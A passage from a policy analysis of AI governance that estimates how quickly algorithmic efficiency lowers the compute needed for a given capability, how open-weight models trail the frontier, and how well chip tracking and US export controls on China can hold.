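| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 1.6× if AlexNet's training had stopped earlier |
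| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability on 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least training compute for a given score on a ten-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 3.5× | – |
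| Gundlach | Training compute for a small model's loss | 2019–2026 | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference compute for a given score | Pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | Recent years | 10× | 2–50× |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text after pre-training, while Scher's is based on how well finished models answer questions and carry out tasks. Finished models also benefit from post-training, so Scher's figure should be higher even if both are right. The estimates also differ in how they treat distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Scher includes distilled models because followers will in practice learn from whatever models exist. The 2025 paper leaves them out of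 its main estimate because the compute used to train a distilled model doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one.

The estimated rate also depends on the method. A line through the most efficient models requires few assumptions, but it often has only five or six points, so a single wrong compute estimate can tilt it. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year until Scher corrected errors in the compute figures of a few models. Some models are also unusually efficient because of luck or specialisation. According to the MIT study, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and release date. A method that always picks the model that used the least compute will tend to pick extreme cases. As developers release more models, that minimum is likely to fall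 even if typical efficiency stays the same.

Statistical models use more of the data and are less sensitive to single points, but they need assumptions about how compute, capability and time relate. The main estimates in both of Ho's papers assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with scale, some of the measured progress comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas.

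Missing data limits every method, because leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The datasets therefore favour open models and depend on outside estimates for the rest. These gaps can make the compute needed for a given capability appear to fall faster than it did. For example, Grok 3 is the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the higher capability levels, and it used a very large amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 had reached a similar level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including o1 would have lowered the starting point and made the fall since then less steep.

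Parker Whitfill, an economist who has also estimated the rate of progress, raised a related objection. Ho's 2024 model treats algorithmic quality as a function of the date alone, as if all developers were equally good at any given time. If a developer with poor algorithms reaches a capability first by using a lot of compute, and a better developer soon matches it with much less, the data show a rapid gain, even though the better algorithms may have existed all along. Something like this happened in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3. The two models were in the same capability range and Claude had used far less compute, but the field's algorithms had not become several times as efficient in that week.

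The bias can also make progress look slower than it is. If the most efficient developer arrives first, its rivals may need years of real progress to match its compute use, and the data will show almost no gain. But Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reports Whitfill's estimate that true growth could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated, and calls this potentially devastating. The MIT study partly addresses the objection by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer, and it still finds shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year. However, it assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant over time.

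Benchmarks may also overstate progress, because developers can train models specifically for well-known tests, making them appear more capable than they are in ordinary use. To measure this effect, Ho and colleagues compared how capable models appeared on benchmarks that leading developers had reported and on benchmarks they had not. Models appeared only 0.12 capability units better on the reported ones, about a fifth of the frontier's yearly gain, and the difference was not statistically significant. Deliberate targeting therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the measured progress. However, the comparison cannot rule out a broader bias in which all benchmarks cover the skills that are easiest to measure and improve.

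Reasoning models make training compute a less complete measure of the compute a capability needs. They often work through thousands of words before they answer, so they reach a given score with less training but more inference. Scher argues that the extra inference hardly matters for catastrophic risks, because running a model for one task is cheap compared with what many malicious actors can spend. In one experiment Scher cites, AI-developed attacks on software cost about $24 per success. For tasks that take much longer, the extra inference could be a real obstacle.

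Post-training remains poorly measured because developers publish hardly any figures for the compute it takes. Epoch AI's review collects estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as using about 10 times the training compute would have, and that individual post-training techniques usually brought gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the compute. These were one-time improvements, and nobody knows how often to expect another. If they keep coming, the old figure of 3-fold a year is too low for finished models, but if reasoning was a rare jump, rates measured between 2023 and 2025 will overstate future ones.

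### A check against GPT-3

Comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, avoids some of these problems. Both took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b, a small model with openly available weights, does much better on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Ho's review for Epoch AI uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement without better algorithms. The result is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

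Over five years, such a gain compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, whereas a gain of 10-fold a year would have compounded to 100,000-fold. The comparison covers a longer period than most recent studies, and both models come from the same company, which reduces the effect of differences between developers. But it uses only one pair of models and one test. The newer model also uses reasoning, which should increase the measured gain.

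Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year can still be right if progress has accelerated since reasoning models appeared, but it is much harder to believe as a long-run average. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it implausible that new algorithms alone produced such an improvement, and suggests that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of it.

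### What range can a policymaker defend?

A policymaker who wants to keep everyone below a fixed capability should use a rate of catch-up progress that includes post-training, since a follower can use every available technique. Reasonable planning figures are 3-fold a year at the low end and 10-fold at the high end. The MIT study's 3.5-fold, the 2025 paper's 6-fold and the comparison with GPT-3 mostly fall between them. The policymaker should also test plans against Ho's outer limits of 2-fold and 50-fold, because neither is far-fetched. Barnett's range of 3- to 60-fold starts at the most familiar estimate, so it leaves out the slower rates that the speedrun and several other studies support.

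A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly at any rate in this range. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only 2-fold a year, the yearly review that Sastry and colleagues recommend is a minimum.

The time available for a larger response varies much more. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a government needs three years to pass a law and put it into effect. The table shows how many H100s, running for a full year at 40% of peak speed, could then train a model with that capability:

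| Fall per year | Total fall after three years | Compute then needed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100s |
| 3× | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 300 H100s |
| 10× | 1,000-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 8 H100s |
| 50× | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 H100 for about three weeks |

If the compute needed falls 2- or 3-fold a year, then after a three-year delay the new law would still apply to hardware that inspectors have some chance of finding. If it falls 10-fold a year, the training run would by then fit on half of the 16-chip cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The present evidence is not good enough to tell these rates apart, so it is unclear whether a three-year delay would be tolerable or ruinous.

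The last row deserves less weight than the others. Researchers measured the fastest rates over two years or less, and a 125,000-fold fall is more than fifteen times as large as the biggest one in the MIT data, which was for a low score that small models could reach. A government could reasonably prepare for a 50-fold fall in a single year without assuming that two more would follow. Much of the uncertainty exists because outside researchers lack figures that developers already have. If developers told a regulator how much compute they used for pre-training and post-training, the regulator could estimate the rate for the most capable models far better than outside researchers can now.

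## Do efficiency gains help small developers catch up or help the largest stay ahead?

A fall in the compute needed for a given capability helps some developers more than others. The formulas so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. But some of the most important algorithms save little in small runs and much more in large ones, which favours developers who already have many chips. Better training data and the outputs of existing models can do more for small developers. How fast governments lose leverage over small developers depends on which of these effects is stronger.

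### Algorithms that save more in larger runs

A scale-dependent innovation is an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that the avoidable part of an old algorithm's loss falls as a × C^(−b), where C is training compute, and that a new algorithm's falls as a′ × C^(−b′). A developer who switches can match what the old algorithm achieved with C while using less compute, by a factor of

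gain = k × C^(1 − b/b′)

where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same for every run. If b′ is larger than b, the gain keeps growing as runs get larger, even when nobody invents anything new.

The most direct evidence for such innovations comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which a team based mostly at MIT published in November 2025 and later revised. The team looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

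In the first version of the paper, the tested improvements together made the modern transformer 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. The team could not easily test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Adding other papers' estimates for these raised the total to about 60-fold, leaving a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

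Improvements also added less in combination than they did alone. In the revised version, the individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. By contrast, as compute increased, a transformer with older components improved at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the later refinements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

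The team identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, the researchers behind the Chinchilla model showed that model size and data should grow together. The older rule needs only slightly more compute than the newer one in small runs, but up to about 10 times as much in the largest.

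Extending these curves to larger runs gave a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, along the historical path of rising compute. The move to transformers contributed 846-fold, about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla correction contributed almost 10-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same projection to estimate a gain of about 155-fold for a developer who never used more than 10^18 FLOP. Over eight years, the two gains average 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

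These projections are fragile. The transformer experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10^17, while the projection runs to 10^23. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes therefore produce large errors in the projected gain. The projected gain up to 2023 fell from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold between the two versions of *On the Origin*, and results in one sensitivity test ranged from 485- to 35,860-fold. The small-scale figure is no more certain, since a passage in the first version gives a ten-year gain of only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs.

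The revision changed the numbers more than the broad finding. The transformer's share of the logarithmic gain was 68% in the first version and 72% in the second. Forethought adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which the MIT team counted as a fixed 2-fold, probably depends on scale too. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10^20. The size of the gain differed between the studies, but in both it grew with compute. Nobody has cleanly measured whether the training that produces reasoning models follows the same pattern, but it may, because it rewards a model's successes and a weak model has few.

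### How small is a small developer?

If these results hold, a developer with little compute gains less from published algorithms than the headline rates suggest. At 1.9-fold a year, a cluster of 16 H100s would need almost ten years to close a 500-fold gap, compared with 5.7 years at 3-fold. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training compute would stay effective longer than the draft treaty's calculations imply. Those calculations use a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but part of that fall may come from the growth of training runs, which the cap would stop. If so, the case for also banning algorithmic research would be weaker.

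But 10^18 FLOP is very little compute. A single H100 can perform that much in about 40 minutes, and sixteen of them can perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is more than *On the Origin* treats as typical of notable models in 2025, so according to its curves, a cluster of this size gets nearly the full benefit of the transformer. The developers who concern regulators are small only compared with companies that train with 10^26 FLOP. Scale dependence would hold these smaller developers back if future inventions help only in runs of that size, but no published experiment covers that range.

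Scale dependence also casts more doubt on Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 3-fold progress a year than on MIRI's much higher estimates. An algorithm that worked only in very large training runs would not have helped the efficient smaller models that MIRI tracked. Those models still improved quickly, so something besides architecture must have helped them.

### Better data and distillation

Better data is a strong candidate. Ho reports researcher Beren Millidge's argument that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and often synthetic data (text that other models generate), much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for training reasoning models, and that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

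Expensive data favours rich developers at first, but it does not restrain their competitors the way a chip shortage does. A data set costs almost nothing to copy. Competitors can also obtain much of what a developer paid for by training their own models on its finished model's answers. This method, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a language model from 2018, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This saving was possible only because somebody else had already trained BERT.

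Distillation depends on an existing model, so it can cheaply bring a follower close to a level that another developer has reached, but it does little to help a leader reach a new one. In another of its newsletters, from early 2025, Epoch AI therefore describes distillation as producing mostly an access effect.

Some data improvements favour small training runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved results when compute was scarce but worsened them when it was plentiful, the reverse of the transformer's effect. The choice among ordinary web data sets matters less, since *On the Origin* finds that most of the common ones are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency.

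Ho doubts that data and scale dependence fully explain the measured progress. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast rates of progress. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain why models improved considerably in the year before Ho's February 2026 review, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Compute at the frontier, efficiency behind it

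*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) shows, in one set of models, that efficiency gains help small developers catch up and also help the largest stay ahead. The researchers estimated how much of a model's performance was explained by its compute, release period and developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model. They measured MMLU-Pro scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because percentage scores flatten out near 0 and 100. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds.

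The table applies this method to two comparisons. One follows the best model in the data over time, and the other follows the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% after a correction for guessing.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | Up almost 5,000-fold | Down 50-fold |
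| Effect of compute on log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict, so additional compute accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier. The researchers attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Shared progress produced a 7.5-fold gain, much smaller than the almost 5,000-fold increase in actual compute.

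Behind the frontier, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and about half of the improvement came from developer-specific methods. The cut is partly due to how the researchers counted compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the researchers did not count the compute that went into the larger model. A small developer could do the same with any open model, but could not have reached the result from scratch with so little compute.

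Individual developers' efficiency advantages reached 61-fold but varied widely, even among major companies. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Some of these advantages may come from data that others can imitate, not from secret methods. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge cites as a success for synthetic data, are small and do well on tests of this kind.

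Separate results for large and small models are consistent with the idea that progress depends on scale. The researchers split the major developers' 122 models into halves by training compute. By the study's formula, shared progress was equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute in the larger half and a 1.7-fold increase in the smaller. However, each figure comes from only 61 models, and the smaller half's figure is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

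The estimate for the frontier depends on uncertain inputs. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI lists for xAI's later Grok 4. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would have contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9. Extra compute also helped large models less than small ones. Using the rate for the larger half of the models would lower compute's contribution to 1.7, and making both changes would lower it to about 1.3, or half of the total improvement. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but its share would be well below 80–90%. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this outside source, compute remained the main driver of frontier progress.

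A more serious limit is that the "Secret Sauce" study leaves out reasoning models. The researchers excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. In an analysis that included them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, before reasoning models came to dominate the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4 and about a sixtieth of the study's figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls the estimate speculative, but even a large error would leave GPT-5 well below GPT-4.5. The study is therefore good evidence about what drove progress at the frontier until early 2025, but weak evidence about the period since.

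### Why leaders keep buying more compute

More efficient algorithms could let leading developers do the same work with fewer chips. Many commentators expected this after DeepSeek released V3, which performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. If they had been right, frontier developers would gradually have needed smaller clusters, which regulators would have found harder to detect.

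Epoch AI argued in its early 2025 newsletter that efficiency gains would raise spending. Because of the performance effect, developers can expect more from a large training run, which makes it a better investment. Lower costs also attract more customers for AI services, especially if those services can replace human labour. V3's main innovations should keep working in much larger runs, so they gave leading companies a reason to do such runs and followers a cheaper way to catch up.

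No economic law guarantees this result. Cars with better fuel economy tend to reduce spending on fuel. Computers' share of US economic output rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as computing became much cheaper, then declined after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid such saturation for as long as new models can take on new kinds of work.

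Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving. This contradicts the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, though it does not prove that efficiency caused the rise, because investors may have had other reasons. Spending has kept growing since. Besides the 3.5-fold yearly rise in frontier training costs, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Capital spending also pays for inference, so it is only an indirect measure of the size of training runs.

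Rising spending keeps the most capable developers visible to regulators, because they keep building clusters too large to hide. This depends on continued investment. If investors lost confidence, the leaders' training runs would stop growing while algorithms and data continued to improve, and smaller developers would catch up faster.

### The lag of open-weight models

Small developers, and people who don't develop models at all, can also wait for someone else to publish a capable model. One of the most useful measures of the access effect is therefore how long it takes for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to match the best closed models.

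*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may reach such scores privately before releasing a model, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

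Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that open models are improving faster than closed ones, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

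Dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly than these averages suggest. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

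All these lags are much shorter than the 3.3 years a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need to catch up alone if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. To use a published model, the small developer needs only the few chips required to run it.

The organisations that publish these models are not small. Epoch AI has training compute estimates for eight leading open models released between May 2025 and January 2026, all between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest of these runs, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, would occupy 2,000 H100s for almost four months at 30% of peak speed and cost about $29 million at 2024 cloud prices. That is far beyond an individual's means but well within those of many companies.

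Kimi K2.5 also shows that a follower can need much less compute than the leaders. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4, differences well within the margin of error. It was released less than seven months after both, and used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute and less than an eightieth of Grok 4's. Neither ratio reliably measures the rate of progress, because the estimates for both closed models are speculative and Grok 4 may have used its compute inefficiently. The estimate for GPT-4 is firmer, and Kimi K2.5 scored more than 20 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute.

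### Does staying ahead protect anyone?

The access effect is strongest for capabilities that some developer has already reached, which then spread to others within months through data, distillation and published weights. The performance effect, visible in the leaders' growing budgets and in architectures that reward large runs, keeps the newest capabilities with a few developers. Small developers are reaching the capabilities the leaders had recently, while the leaders advance to new ones. The "Secret Sauce" study concludes that no developer is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute, so controls on chips can still affect which country or company leads.

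When a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the leading developer's advantage only gives defenders time to prepare. In hacking, they have six to seven months to repair vulnerabilities before anyone can download an equally capable model, but many systems go longer than that without installing updates. A few months' notice helps much less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

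A government would therefore have to act before the weights are public. It still has some leverage then, because developers of leading open models need thousands of chips, and a regulator could make them test for dangerous capabilities before release. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss all eight models in Epoch AI's data, because it is at least 17 times the compute used to train any of them. A rule in one country would also miss models developed elsewhere, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

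## How long can control over chips and data centres last?

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a capability requires, but they don't help a country make chips. A government can therefore lose control over who reaches a particular capability and still influence who owns most of the world's computing power. Its control over hardware weakens separately, as chips accumulate in places that nobody monitors and countries outside the present supply chain learn to make their own.

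### New chips, sold chips and untracked chips

New AI chips come from a few factories, where a regulator could register each one before it leaves. A chip sold three years ago may have changed hands several times. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already in use. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no formal records. Some governments may also refuse to cooperate. A state might keep chips in military data centres closed to inspectors, or stockpile them secretly because it expects a ban. Even a government that declares all its chips has to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding more.

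Inspectors could search for data centres instead of tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be less reliable, because a hidden data centre may be hard to detect, while advanced chips all pass through a narrow supply chain. Advances in distributed training make the search even harder, because developers can more practically split a large run among smaller sites.

The longer chip tracking is delayed, the more chips will have been sold before it begins. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia ships in 2026 will provide as much computing capacity as 23 million H100s. A tracking scheme that begins in 2027 will have to find all of those chips after their sale.

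A scheme for tracking AI chips could find nearly all of them and still fail, because the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and that is less than 0.04% of Nvidia's output for 2026. If inspectors tracked 99.9% of that output, the rest would still equal 23,000 H100s, almost three times what the run needs.

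The share that a ban can tolerate also shrinks over time. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs n H100-equivalents today out of a world total of N. If algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year and the world total grows s-fold a year, then after t years:

tolerable untracked share = n / (N × (g × s)^t)

With g at 3 and s at 2, the tolerable share falls by a factor of six every year. This is a worst case, because it assumes somebody could bring the untracked chips together. Eight thousand chips scattered among thousands of unrelated owners are much less dangerous than the same chips in one building.

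### How concentrated is AI computing?

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Avi Parrack of Forethought puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), while Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, starts from a ratio of about six to one between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms.

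In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be in operation. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the company would have installed.

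The result was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is nevertheless one of the largest AI sites in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

A 14-fold difference is a large advantage for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it is much less useful to one that wants to keep everybody below a fixed level of capability. One Chinese data centre, Horinger, is already large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Hardware with its capacity could complete the run in about seven weeks at 30% of peak speed, although Huawei's chips may achieve less than 30% in practice and the site probably has many other users.

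In the Horinger study, Cottier and Bye could identify the site and tell which buildings were likely to contain AI chips, but their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is 13 times the 8,000 chips that could do a 10^26 run in a year. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but inspectors would need access to the building to be sure that nobody had moved a few thousand chips out of it.

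### How Chinese developers obtained American chips

US export controls on China are the longest test so far of control over AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on abilities governments mostly lack. Officials would need to know who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips diverted through other countries, and prevent restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power.

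Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That is roughly the power a million H100s would draw. By comparison, Huawei's entire production for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China lists the country where a server was made, while Taiwan lists the country it shipped the server to, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Some of these servers are ordinary and need no licence. But those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues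 think only the presence of AI chips in many of them can explain that price. They put the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. The price is good evidence that the trade exists but weaker evidence of its size, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

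The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days (by mid-February 2027) or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

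"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is small compared with a frontier cluster, but a single developer using the whole allowance could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about ten months. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the next year, that developer could reach the same capability in a little over three months.

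The rule had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally has a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast based on unnamed sources, not a measured effect of the rule.

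If open models were released less often, their users would fall further behind between releases than the lag on release day suggests. Suppose a new Kimi model arrives three months behind the best closed model and no other open developer does better. By the time the next version appeared, users of open models would be nine months behind if releases were six months apart, and fifteen months behind if they were twelve months apart.

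If Chinese progress does slow, chip restrictions may not be the only reason. American AI companies have also begun to stop Chinese competitors from distilling their models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both measures as hurting Chinese developers at once. The combined effect of the two measures will be easier to observe than the effect of each one alone.

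### How much can Huawei replace?

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will ship almost four times as many as Huawei, and its chips are far more powerful on average. Huawei's output of computing capacity will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

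The main limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory. Its leading chip in 2025 combined processors made by TSMC with Korean memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

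Even with more memory, Huawei would still lag behind Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. US and allied controls on lithography machines are partly responsible for this growing gap, since they prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from packing transistors as densely as TSMC does. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably remain around four years behind until then.

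Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than these comparisons suggest. When a model generates text, the hardware repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's newest Ascend and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

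Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article from a platform for sharing open models, reports that some Chinese-made chips have started to run popular models. Every chip that Huawei supplies for this purpose can free an American one for training.

Training AI models is harder on Chinese chips than on Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, a Chinese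 company can already do large training runs without American hardware, even if less efficiently.

Although Huawei's share is small, the chips it makes in 2026 could in theory carry out about 110 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. American controls can limit how many runs of this size China carries out, but preventing every one would require China's cooperation.

### Did the controls buy time or encourage independence?

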